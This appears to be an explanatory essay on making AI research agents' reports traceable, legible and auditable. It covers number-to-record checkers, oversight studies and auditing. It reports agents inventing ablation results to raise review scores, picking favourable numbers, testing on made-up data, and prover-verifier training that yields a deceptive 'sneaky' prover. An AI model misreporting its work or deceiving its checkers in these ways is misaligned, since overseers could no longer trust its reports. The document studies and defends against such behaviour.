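The head of the laboratory won't read the run list, so the summary has to give the list's main figures next to the result. The easiest remedy is to require the agent to state how many results each selected one was chosen from. The agent could write: "Variant 14 had the lowest lie rate of the 20 variants we tried (22%, against an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 4 points). Ten new models trained with it averaged 29%." She can see from those two sentences that the variant probably does nothing.

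## Traceability: linking each claim to the run that produced it

The head of the laboratory may want to check the 22% for variant 14 herself. This takes a few minutes if the report links the number to the run that produced it, and could take days if it doesn't. A claim is traceable if a reader can get from it to the exact part of the record that supports it. For a lie rate, that means the entry in the result file, along with the settings, seed and code version used to produce it.

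Every unfaithful claim is untraceable, because nothing in the record supports it, but so are some faithful claims, such as the correct 24% in a project folder with two scoring scripts. So if an auditor can't trace a number, either the number is wrong or the agent kept poor records, and she can't tell which without more work.

### Why finding the number isn't enough

The simplest test is to search the agent's files for the reported number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this on the numbers they had labeled by hand. The search found every supported number, but it also accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the papers they used for development and 87% of those in papers they held back for a final test.

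Most of the unsupported numbers were in the files but were misattributed. Others can match a number in the files by coincidence. If each of the hundred runs saves thirty percentages, given to one decimal place and spread evenly between 0 and 100, a made-up percentage has a 95% chance of matching at least one of them.

### Checking the words around the number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that tests whether a number belongs to the result the sentence describes. It uses no language model, so anyone can rerun it and get the same verdicts. It works in six steps:

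1. Extract the claims. The program collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and at least two significant digits. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts, indices and years. With each number it keeps the surrounding 160 characters of prose or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. Index the record. The program collects the numbers in the result files and logs, each with its label, meaning the field names, column header or log line it appears under and the file's path. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number that the agent typed is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
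3. Match the values. An entry matches if it equals the claim after rounding to the claim's precision. For percentages, 0.0804 matches 8.04%. The program ignores matches in bulk data, such as tables with more than 200 rows.
4. Score the shared words. The program compares the words around the claim with the words in each matching entry's label and keeps the best score.
5. Try ten decoys. The program repeats the scoring with ten slightly different values in place of the reported one.
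6. Give a verdict. The program certifies the claim if its score is at least 0.12 and beats all ten decoys. If no entry matches, the claim is "untraced". Otherwise it is "unattributed".

The score in step 4 is:

score = shared words ÷ (√(different words in the two together) × √(words around the claim))

Suppose the laboratory's report contains the sentence "Models trained with the new method had a refusal rate of 20.0%". Removing the small words and the figure leaves six words: models, trained, new, method, refusal and rate. The result file labels the figure "new method, refusal rate, mean", which has five words, four of them also in the sentence. The sentence and label together contain seven different words, so the score is 4 ÷ (√7 × √6), or about 0.62. Dividing by the number of different words penalizes long, generic labels that would overlap with almost any sentence.

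For a claim with *d* decimal places, the decoys in step 5 are:

decoy = reported value + *k* × 10^−*d*, where *k* = ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8, ±10

*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the claim) ÷ 11

The program requires *p* to be at most 0.1. A single decoy that does as well as the claim prevents certification, because it raises *p* from 1/11 (about 0.09) to 2/11 (about 0.18). A tie means that many neighboring values in the file have similar labels, so the words can't be used to tell which value the sentence refers to.

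In one of the papers, an agent wrote that a "half-chain entropy", a measure of entanglement in a quantum system, rose to 0.8749 bits. The better of the two matching entries is labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and has the value 0.87487, which rounds to 0.8749. Its score is 0.38. The decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, skipping the reported value. None of them scores as high, so the program certifies the claim.

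In another paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. A plain search would have accepted this value because it matches 24 entries. But the highest-scoring match is a training setting that scores 0.11, just under the threshold, so the program leaves the claim unattributed. Human annotators agreed with both verdicts.

### How often the checker is right

The researchers fixed the threshold before they labeled any numbers, so they couldn't have tuned it to fit their labels. Of the 85 claims the program certified, the annotators found 78 traceable, or 92%. In the held-back papers, they found 27 of 29 traceable.

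The scoring and the decoys prevent different mistakes. Scoring the shared words raised the share of correct certifications from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoy test didn't raise it further, and it removed 17 correct certifications but only one wrong one. The decoy test helped when the researchers gave the program deliberately wrong values. The program certified 19% of those without the test and 1.3% with it. So the decoys are worth keeping if invented numbers are a concern, but someone worried mainly about misattribution could drop them.

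Exact words also matter more than general meaning. The researchers replaced the word score with one from a small model that measures similarity of meaning, tuned to be equally precise. That version certified 21 of 129 test claims, compared with 57 for the original. A label like "rel_l2_std" differs from the label for a mean by a few letters, and a measure designed for ordinary sentences tends to miss the difference.

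The program can still certify a misattributed number. Suppose the laboratory's agent had written that models trained with the new method had a refusal rate of 4.0%, which is the ordinary models' rate. The matching entry, "ordinary, refusal rate, mean", shares two words with the sentence and scores about 0.29, well above 0.12. If no decoy scores as high, the program will certify the claim. The program only scores entries with the reported value, so it never finds the entry that fits the sentence better, which holds 20.0%.

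The larger drawback is that the program certifies only about 23% of claims. In a report with 200 numbers, it would certify about 46, and perhaps four of those would be wrong. The other 154 would need another method.

Treating those 154 as false would be a mistake. Annotators could trace 19 of the 31 held-back claims that the program didn't certify, and 61 of 95 in the development papers. The researchers examined 37 traceable claims that the program had missed. In 13 cases, it had found the right entry but scored it slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and the words describing them diluted the overlap. In six, neighboring values had equally good labels. In the other 18, a different entry scored highest, often a log line or one with a generic label.

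### Adding a language model

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tested an LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, on this task. For each claim, they gave it the same material as the annotators: the labeling guide, the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries. It recognized 95% of the traceable claims, compared with 49% for the program in the same sample. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, while the program accepted seven. All 19 were misattributed numbers. A model seems to accept a plausible sentence when a matching value appears in the entries, even if that value belongs to something else.

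The two methods work better together. The researchers report totals for 129 claims that they hadn't used for tuning, and from these we can work out what happened when the methods agreed and disagreed:

| Verdict | Claims | Traceable, according to the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 52 | 51 |
| Only the LLM accepted | 50 | 40 |
| Only the program accepted | 5 | 0 |
| Neither accepted | 22 | 3 |

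The LLM rejected five of the six claims the program had wrongly certified. A laboratory could therefore accept a number when both methods accept it and send the rest to a person, starting with those both rejected. The sample contained extra claims that the program had certified, so fewer claims in a whole paper would fall into the first row. The LLM relied on the program to find the candidate entries, so it couldn't have done this well on its own.

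### Differences between agents

The researchers then ran the program on the papers from the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. It produced results for 99 of the 135 papers, which contained 14,577 numbers. Most of the others had result files that were too large to process.

| Agent | Papers checked | Numbers | Average share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 113 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 729 | 62.8% |
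| Kimi K3 | 15 | 1,950 | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 1,746 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 1,206 | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 3,301 | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 1,820 | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 1,563 | 8.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 2,149 | 7.8% |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the two OpenAI agents report more traceable numbers. They reject the possibility that the program just reads those agents' files more easily, because it certified 50% of the claims they had labeled traceable for Sol and 49% of those for the other agents. But this comparison is weak because the researchers deliberately drew about 40% of each paper's sample from certified claims, which pushes the two percentages closer together whatever the true rates are.

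The table suggests that the program reads some files more easily than others. If it certifies 63% of Sol's numbers and is usually right, it must be finding at least half of Sol's traceable numbers, compared with only about a third across all agents. Part of the gap is probably because some agents label their results in the same words they use in their papers. This habit is useful because it also helps human readers, but the other agents' numbers aren't necessarily wrong.

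Claude Opus 5.5 is the most puzzling case because the benchmark's LLM judge rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's, yet the program certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge had only two or three criteria per paper about tracing numbers, and Opus 5.5 may report its headline figures more carefully than its other numbers. Of the 14 uncertified claims the researchers read, some were traceable but appeared in sentences crowded with numbers, and others were values the agent had calculated while writing and never saved.

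### Recording the links during the work

Recording a number's source when the agent writes the number down should be easier than working it out afterwards. *Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony, 2024) describes data-to-paper, an early system that does this. The system guides ChatGPT models through 17 steps, from a dataset to a finished paper. A conventional program controls which earlier results the model receives at each step, so the program can track the source of every number the model cites.

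In the linked version of a paper, a reader can click on a number to reach the table it came from, then the output file behind the table, and then the lines of code that produced the file. If the model transformed the number, the first link leads to a note with the formula. For example, the note for "the new method cut lying by a fifth" would show how that figure was calculated from 30% and 24%.

Without human help, the system made fundamental errors in about 10% to 20% of its papers on simple problems, and it consistently failed on complex ones. Given data on infections among healthcare workers, for example, it merged two files incorrectly or combined time intervals in a way that distorted the data. Ifargan and colleagues found these errors in papers they generated before adding the links, so we don't know how much the links would have helped. They would have led a reader to the faulty code,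 but the reader would still have had to spot the fault.

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system from Google in which the writing agent itself links each sentence containing a number to a line of the experiment log. A program then compares the number with that line. Of 639 numbers in 15 papers, 627 passed, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in the name of an 80GB graphics processor.

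That 98% is less impressive than it looks, because this check only compares each number with the log line the agent chose, and allows a difference of up to 5%. A lie rate of 25% would pass against a log line that gives 24%. A misattributed number would also pass if the agent cited the line it had taken the number from. The system separately checks that the main score matches the best run, but it doesn't do this for other numbers.

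Meng and colleagues found such misattributions when they audited an older system, Sakana's AI Scientist-v2. In one case, the submitted solution scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from a different experiment in which the agent had removed part of the method. The model writing the paper had seen summaries of every stage and picked the most favorable number. Four of that system's seven failed score checks had the same cause.

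ScientistOne also deletes all its tags before producing the final paper. The tags help the system correct its drafts, but readers of the paper can't follow them. A laboratory that wants traceable reports should keep the tags.

### Claims as records

A tag that links a claim in a draft to its run disappears when the agent rewrites the sentence. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each claim its own entry in the record, with a permanent identifier. The entry would list the evidence for the claim, ideally down to the exact field and value, and every verdict a checker has given on it.

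They sketch how this would work for a wrong number. A program extracts claim 23 from the fourth draft of a paper. The claim gives a figure of 87.4 and cites the metrics of run 7. A checker reads those metrics, finds 84.7 and adds a failed verdict to the record. A reviewer can then list every claim in the final paper that has a failed verdict or no evidence, without reading thousands of log entries. Nobody can delete anything from the record, so the old claim and its failed verdict remain even if the agent corrects the number.

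The proposal, from Argonne National Laboratory, also separates derivation from support, which ordinary logs tend to mix up. A sentence can derive from an earlier draft without any support in the data, and a log that records only derivation would make that sentence look well sourced.

Yin and colleagues haven't tested whether such records help reviewers. They suggest comparing how long reviewers take to find unsupported claims with and without the records. They also leave open how much to record. If every temporary file gets an entry, the record becomes as hard to read as the log it was meant to replace.

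*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) includes a ledger, a table that lists the file and line behind every numerical claim, and a program has rechecked every row. *Paper Pilot* (2026) is stricter. It requires every number, plot and claim to link to the code version, data, seed, computing environment and logs behind it, and it doesn't allow unsupported claims in the paper. However, its designers haven't yet built the software to enforce these rules.

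Claims can also go out of date after they are linked. If the laboratory fixes a bug in the scoring script after the agent has written its report, every number that depends on the script may be out of date, even though each still links to a real file. Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch* (a different project from Karpathy's script), built a ledger for such corrections. When a result changes, a program follows the links from that result to the claims that depend on it, marks those claims and blocks the paper until someone has dealt with them.

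This works only if the links are complete. In tests on artificial data, removing 5% of the links let 17% of the invalid statements through. The share is higher than 5% because one claim often depends on several links. If a claim depends on four links and each has a 5% chance of being missing, there is a 19% chance that at least one is missing. False links also do harm. When Kumar and colleagues added 10% false links, 23% of the invalid statements got through, because a false link can make a claim appear supported after it has lost its real support.

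### A ledger of 1.92 million numbers

The largest published attempt at linking claims to runs is part of the experiment with 936 agents described in *A Society of AI Scientists*. Maier reports that Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv led the study. The experiment began with one laboratory, grew to five and ended with 35. Human operators supplied hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents posted their studies to a shared server, reviewed one another's work and exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had set up themselves. Most of their experiments trained or examined small open-weight language models, so others could check the results by running the code.

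The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from, or about 2,050 per study. Other agents audited some of the headline findings by recomputing them from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested.

The agents were much worse at interpreting their numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed, although a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real one. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. All of these misinterpretations could have had correct links to real output files.

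Access to the data and code also made it possible to settle disputes. Agents that reviewed only a paper's text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. A guest editor then turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the stored data. The headline conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 tests of major criticisms and in 24 of the 120 tests of minor ones.

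Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with matching human preprints and scored the agents' papers about two points higher, out of ten, on rigor and on matching claims to evidence. But according to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ significantly from the human ones.

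The second half has stronger support. In continual learning, the agents' most popular subject, 20% of their studies introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 90% of human papers accepted at major conferences. Only 11% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76% of the human papers. Those conferences select for novelty, though, and nobody had selected the agents' studies for it.

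### Words, unsaved values and bad experiments

Numbers are the easiest claims to trace, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program doesn't cover all of them. It would skip "ten seeds" and "41 of 41 runs" because they contain only whole numbers.

Claims about actions need links to the code or the action log. If the laboratory's agent writes that the labeling model judged each conversation three times, the link should lead to the lines that call the model. But someone still has to read those lines and compare them with the sentence. One of ScientistOne's papers described a solver that used a language model to guide its search, although the submitted code contained no language model. The system's own checks had missed this. Meng and colleagues also found that their checks missed vague praise such as "near-optimal", because a program has nothing to compare it with.

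Some claims depend on more than one source. "No other variant did better" depends on all twenty variants, so its evidence is the complete run list rather than any one file. "The method makes models more honest" depends on several results and on an argument that connects them. A claim record could list those results, but a person or another model would have to judge the argument.

Nobody can trace a value that the agent calculated while writing and never saved, even if it is correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers into their papers directly from the result files, and they think this would have prevented most of the misattributions they saw. It would certainly prevent copying errors, but an agent could still insert the ordinary models' refusal rate into a sentence about the new method. The report's source would then contain a label such as "ordinary_refusal_rate"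 in that sentence, where a reader or a program could easily notice the mistake. To insert calculated values this way, the agent would have to put the calculation in a script and save the result.

A traceable number can still come from a bad experiment. In the society of agents, one agent withdrew its own study after an editor's warning led it to look for flaws. It found that answers to the benchmark had leaked into the test. The study had reported an accuracy of 91.7%, but without the leak the figure fell to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant. A link from the 91.7% would have led to an output file containing that number. Finding the leak required examining what the model had seen before it answered.

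## Legibility: what lets a person follow and check a report

Even if every number in the report links to the right file, the head of the laboratory may not be able to work out what the numbers mean together. A report is legible if a person with limited time can follow it and tell whether it is right. We can measure the second part by giving readers some right reports and some wrong ones, setting a time limit and counting how many of each they judge correctly:

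legibility score = share of right reports accepted + share of wrong reports rejected − 1

A reader who makes no mistakes scores 1. A reader who accepts everything scores 0, and one who tosses a coin scores 0 on average. Doctors rate diagnostic tests with the same formula, called Youden's index. The score depends on the reader and the time limit as well as the report, since an expert with a free day can follow a report that a manager can't follow in ten minutes.

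Legibility differs from brevity, fluency and persuasiveness. "The method works" is brief, but it gives the reader nothing to check. Fluent prose is pleasant to read even when its claims are false. Persuasive writing makes readers more likely to accept a report, which does harm when the report is wrong. If a more confident style makes readers accept 20 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong reports, the legibility score stays the same.

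### A verified proof that nobody understands

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. The proof also covers a broader statement, the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, for a family of related functions. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *No. 035* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026). At 400 words a page, reading them would take more than four years full-time.

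Other people confirmed the proof within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted these four tests eight days earlier. But passing the tests doesn't explain the proof. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

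Mathematicians can tell that the proof is right without being able to follow it, because the statement is short, experts vetted the statement in advance, and a program can check each step. A report on AI experiments has none of these advantages. No program can prove that a lie rate of 24% means the models became more honest, so the reader has to follow the argument to judge it.

Even a formal check covers only the statement given to the program. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes such a gap in OpenAI's paper on the speed of matrix multiplication. The theorem in the paper allows methods that use division, while the Lean version covers only methods that don't. The gap doesn't make the theorem wrong, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" has to compare the two statements to find out what the computer checked.

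Four days after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed GRH Polymath, an open online collaboration to make sense of the proof. According to Torres, the project aims to coordinate the people checking and simplifying the proof, write a version humans can follow, work out how the proof relates to earlier publications, and explore its new ideas.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide to the original hypothesis, written in the style of classical number theory with the help of three AI systems. The first version had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't prove any of them outright. Its argument is readable but incomplete, and for now mathematicians can only take the complete argument on trust because it is unreadable.

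A team at Anthropic also posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems, in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. Nobody has measured how much the readable edition helps, but the team evidently thought readability was worth making the proof four times as long.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is a useful model for other kinds of report. It divides the argument into fourteen components, links every step to the source code, and marks which parts a program has checked separately. It also identifies the difficult part of the proof, a single estimate from which the rest follows by well-understood steps. A reader with only a week for the proof would know which part to study.

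Mathematicians have been arguing about who should do this explanatory work. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, holds that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain what they did, including which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. She criticizes OpenAI for publishing 372 results across 719 PDFs without doing so. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invite volunteers to improve those write-ups, so readers are now doing the work OpenAI skipped. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, argues that proofs were valuable partly as a sign that somebody understood something, and wants mathematicians to earn academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well.

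The head of the laboratory has a more practical reason to want an explanation. If she knows that the new method lowers the lie rate by making models refuse, she can predict that users will find her next model less helpful. She couldn't predict that from a certificate that the rate fell from 30% to 24%.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that expert readers had many complaints about the agents' writing. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other called for a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude and a separate budget for computing. An author of each original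 paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

Both graders rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 overall and 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. The grader of the personality paper called its prose "dense and heavily hedged". The other grader found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important".

Some faults are easy to count. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review. The personality paper had one diagram and no charts of its results, while the human authors' paper had 15 visualizations. Other faults require more judgment, such as the detector paper's explanations of programming tricks that a reader didn't need and its use of two notations for accuracy.

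The agents' code had a similar problem. They supplied a single script that reproduced every result, which many human researchers don't do. But the rest of the code was scattered across many folders, so a reader could regenerate any number in the paper and still have trouble finding out how the experiment worked.

The graders scored rewritten papers. The agents' first submissions were so hard to read that the researchers asked for a rewrite, one of only three times they stepped in. Asking the agents to write more accessibly therefore wasn't enough to make the papers clear, and without scores for the first submissions, we can't tell how much it helped.

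The hedging came partly from how the agents handled criticism. Both started with ambitious claims and gave them up as experiments failed. The personality agent had planned to report that trained traits carry over to other behavior, but dropped this after an early test found no effect. Later, a comparison with a rival method given the same training budget overturned its new main claim. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One AI reviewer complained of "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

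This is more honest than hiding the failures, and the grader of the detector paper praised its honesty, though he thought it sometimes overstated its limitations. The paper had caveats on nearly everything, but its main negative claim still went well beyond the evidence. After a few signals from inside the model had failed, the agent concluded that no such signal could work, which the grader called "a huge leap".

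The AI reviewers had noticed many of the faults that the human experts considered most serious, but listed these among numerous minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Similarly, if a report lists forty caveats in no particular order, a reader with an hour may never reach the one that matters.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Current models may write better than Opus 4.8, but when the researchers repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol, the paper had misformatted figures and no appendices. The graders had also worked on the same question for months, so they were far better prepared than most readers. The team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs to understand what had gone wrong in the experiments, according to its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended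 AI research*.

### How people read an agent's account of its work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve participants, of people checking an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants could see the agent's plan, its actions, summaries of those actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

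The second study compared three ways to summarize a finished task. The flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. The citation version was a short text with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The specification had a checklist of requirements for the answer and a list of the agent's assumptions, for example that the family would bring no guests. Participants then judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The counts below follow from the published percentages, and the last column applies the formula from the start of this section.

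| Summary | Right answers judged correctly | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 11 of 12 | 9 of 23 | 6.5 minutes | 0.31 |
| Citations | 10 of 12 | 12 of 23 | 6.5 minutes | 0.36 |
| Specification | 12 of 12 | 15 of 23 | 8.7 minutes | 0.65 |

The scores are approximate because for some tasks the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgment. Each summary had its own three tasks, so the specification may have done best because its tasks were easier.

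Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can visit the right website, open the right page and still misread the price, and a flowchart shows those steps but not the misreading. Other participants were reassured simply because the summary offered evidence, and some didn't open every screenshot.

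The readers particularly liked the list of assumptions, and several wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One reader ranked the specification first because it showed this, while the other two summaries only sounded confident.

The specification has its own weakness. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't. An automatic system that trusted the agent would make the same mistake, and a reader who saw a row of ticks would have little reason to look further.

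For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. They measured its effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Participants found errors faster (0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These results give little sign that the interface made the agent's work more legible, but with twelve participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

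Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite further studies of how people oversee agents. In one, four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details in the assistant's output. In another, seventeen developers said in interviews that they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews. A third compared ways to oversee agents that operate computers and found that the choice of method affected how often users encountered a problematic action more than whether they could correct it. These findings suggest that a report should put its most doubtful claim first, while the reader is still paying attention.

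### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

A developer can make reports easier to check by training the model that writes them, instead of redesigning the page. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this with solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The OpenAI team had found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging those solutions.

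The training uses a small model, the verifier, as a stand-in for the human reader. A stronger model, the prover, writes the solutions and plays two roles. Each round has these steps:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using examples with known answers.
2. In the helpful role, the prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
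4. The new solutions go into the verifier's training for the next round, so it learns to resist the latest tricks.

Without the sneaky role, the prover could win by becoming more persuasive. The verifier would accept more solutions, correct or incorrect, and nothing would train it to reject persuasive incorrect ones.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the checker in training was only a small model. They also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions. This training therefore produces both a model that writes clearly and a model that deceives well, and a laboratory that uses it has to make sure the deceptive model never writes its reports.

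Research reports are a harder case because they have no answer key. A laboratory could create one by building artificial records in which it knows the truth. In some records, a new method would reduce lying, and in others it would only make the models refuse more. The helpful agent would earn a reward when its report led the verifier to the right decision, and the sneaky agent would earn one when its report led to the wrong decision. If every sentence also had to be faithful, the sneaky agent could win only through omission, selection and emphasis, so the verifier would learn to look for those.

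Researchers would still need to test the results on people. Long reports bore people but not a small model, so the model might reward reports that are too long for a human. It might also miss things that any researcher would notice.

### Rewriting a misleading paragraph

The complaints and experiments above suggest that a legible report should rank its claims by how much the decision depends on them and name the action that verified each outcome. It should also state where the agent departed from its plan, which runs failed or were dropped, and what would overturn the conclusion.

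Suppose the laboratory's agent has written this about the hundred runs:

> Our method substantially reduces deception. Across 100 completed runs, it cut the lie rate from 30% to 24%, a relative reduction of 20%. A second language model verified every conversation. The models remain helpful, although a small number of conversations were difficult to classify. These results support using the method on larger models.

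The numbers are right and the paragraph is easy to read, but it would lead her to the wrong decision. A legible version might be:

> We found no evidence that the new method makes models more honest when they answer. It mainly makes them refuse more often. Models trained with it lied in 24% of test conversations, against 30% for ordinary models, but they refused in 20%, against 4%. When they did answer, they lied 30% of the time, against 31%. We recomputed these figures from all 100 result files (log step 3,912). The labels are the weakest evidence. A language model labeled each conversation once, and nobody checked its labels, although we had planned to check 200 by hand. With the new method, the labeling model couldn't classify about 15 conversations per run, and our script counts those as honest. Counting them as lies would raise the share of conversations with lies from 24% to 27%. Nine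 of the first 50 runs with the new method crashed because training became unstable. We replaced them with runs using new seeds, and the averages exclude the crashed runs. No ordinary run crashed. We tested only small models and never measured helpfulness. Our conclusion would be wrong if many of the new models' "lies" were labeling errors. If one in six were, and the ordinary models' labels were right, the new models would lie in 25% of their answers.

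This version is almost four times as long as the original, but she could stop after the second sentence and still make a better decision than she would have from the original. It omits the word "verified" because nothing verified the labeling model's labels. It also replaces "difficult to classify" with a number and a rule that she can disagree with.

The last paragraph gives her something she has time to check. She could ask a colleague to read 60 of the conversations that the labeling model marked as lies. At 300 words each, they would take a little over an hour to read. If one in six labels were wrong, the colleague would find about ten errors.

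Researchers have tested only some of these elements on readers:

| Element | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|
| Claims ranked by importance | No test. An expert grader complained that he couldn't tell what was important. |
| Outcomes tied to the action that verified them | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested links to screenshots, a related idea. Readers still misjudged 11 of 23 wrong answers. |
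| Departures from the plan | No direct test. Checklists of requirements and assumptions saved time in one study but barely improved accuracy. |
| Failed and dropped runs | No test. Participants wanted to see what the agent had failed to find. |
| What would overturn the conclusion | No test. |

The laboratory could run the missing test itself. It would write the report in both formats for two experiments, one where the method works and one where it fails. Each reader would get one report and ten minutes, then say whether to adopt the method. Suppose the new format raised the share of wrong reports that readers catch from 39% to 65%, the same gap as between the flowchart and the specification. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the laboratory would need about 57 readers per format for the wrong reports alone.

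## Auditing: how readers find errors that a summary does not show

Even when a report is clear and links every number to its run, the head of the laboratory may want it audited before she trains a large model based on its findings. An auditor compares the summary with the full record of the work. A report can be audited if someone who didn't do the work can get the whole record, search it and rerun the code. Peer reviewers usually work from the text and check whether the argument is coherent, while an auditor also checks whether the experiments happened as described.

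### Why reading the text isn't enough

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes an agent that takes a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method and writes a new paper. An AI reviewer comments on the draft, and the agent revises it. When the reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see whether it matters, the agent often reported ones it had never run, and the review score then went up.

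The reviewer saw only the paper, so it could not notice the invented results. The researchers told the agent not to invent results and gave it a better-organized file of the real ones. The file helped more than the instruction, but neither was enough. When the researchers compared three finished papers with the code and result files, they still found descriptions of experiments that the agent had never run. These tended to be in secondary analyses, which readers check less closely. Two other drafts had higher review scores than one of the three papers but contained more invented numbers and claims.

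Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, show how misleading a paper can be without the record of the work behind it. They asked two research systems to classify sequences of symbols, and secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method tested fairly on them should not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. It had often tested its methods on a small part of the data, or on new data it had made up, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

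They then measured how well an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of flaw. For each kind, they collected 200 research projects, half of them flawed. The model judged every project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable or easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
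| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Results chosen by their test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Random guessing would give 50%. On the scale used earlier for legibility, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the auditor scored 0.03 from the paper and 0.48 with the record.

Even with the record, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Suppose a laboratory audits 1,000 reports, of which 100 have one of these flaws. This auditor would flag 78 of the flawed reports and 270 of the sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. Its instructions also described the flaw to look for, an advantage most auditors lack.

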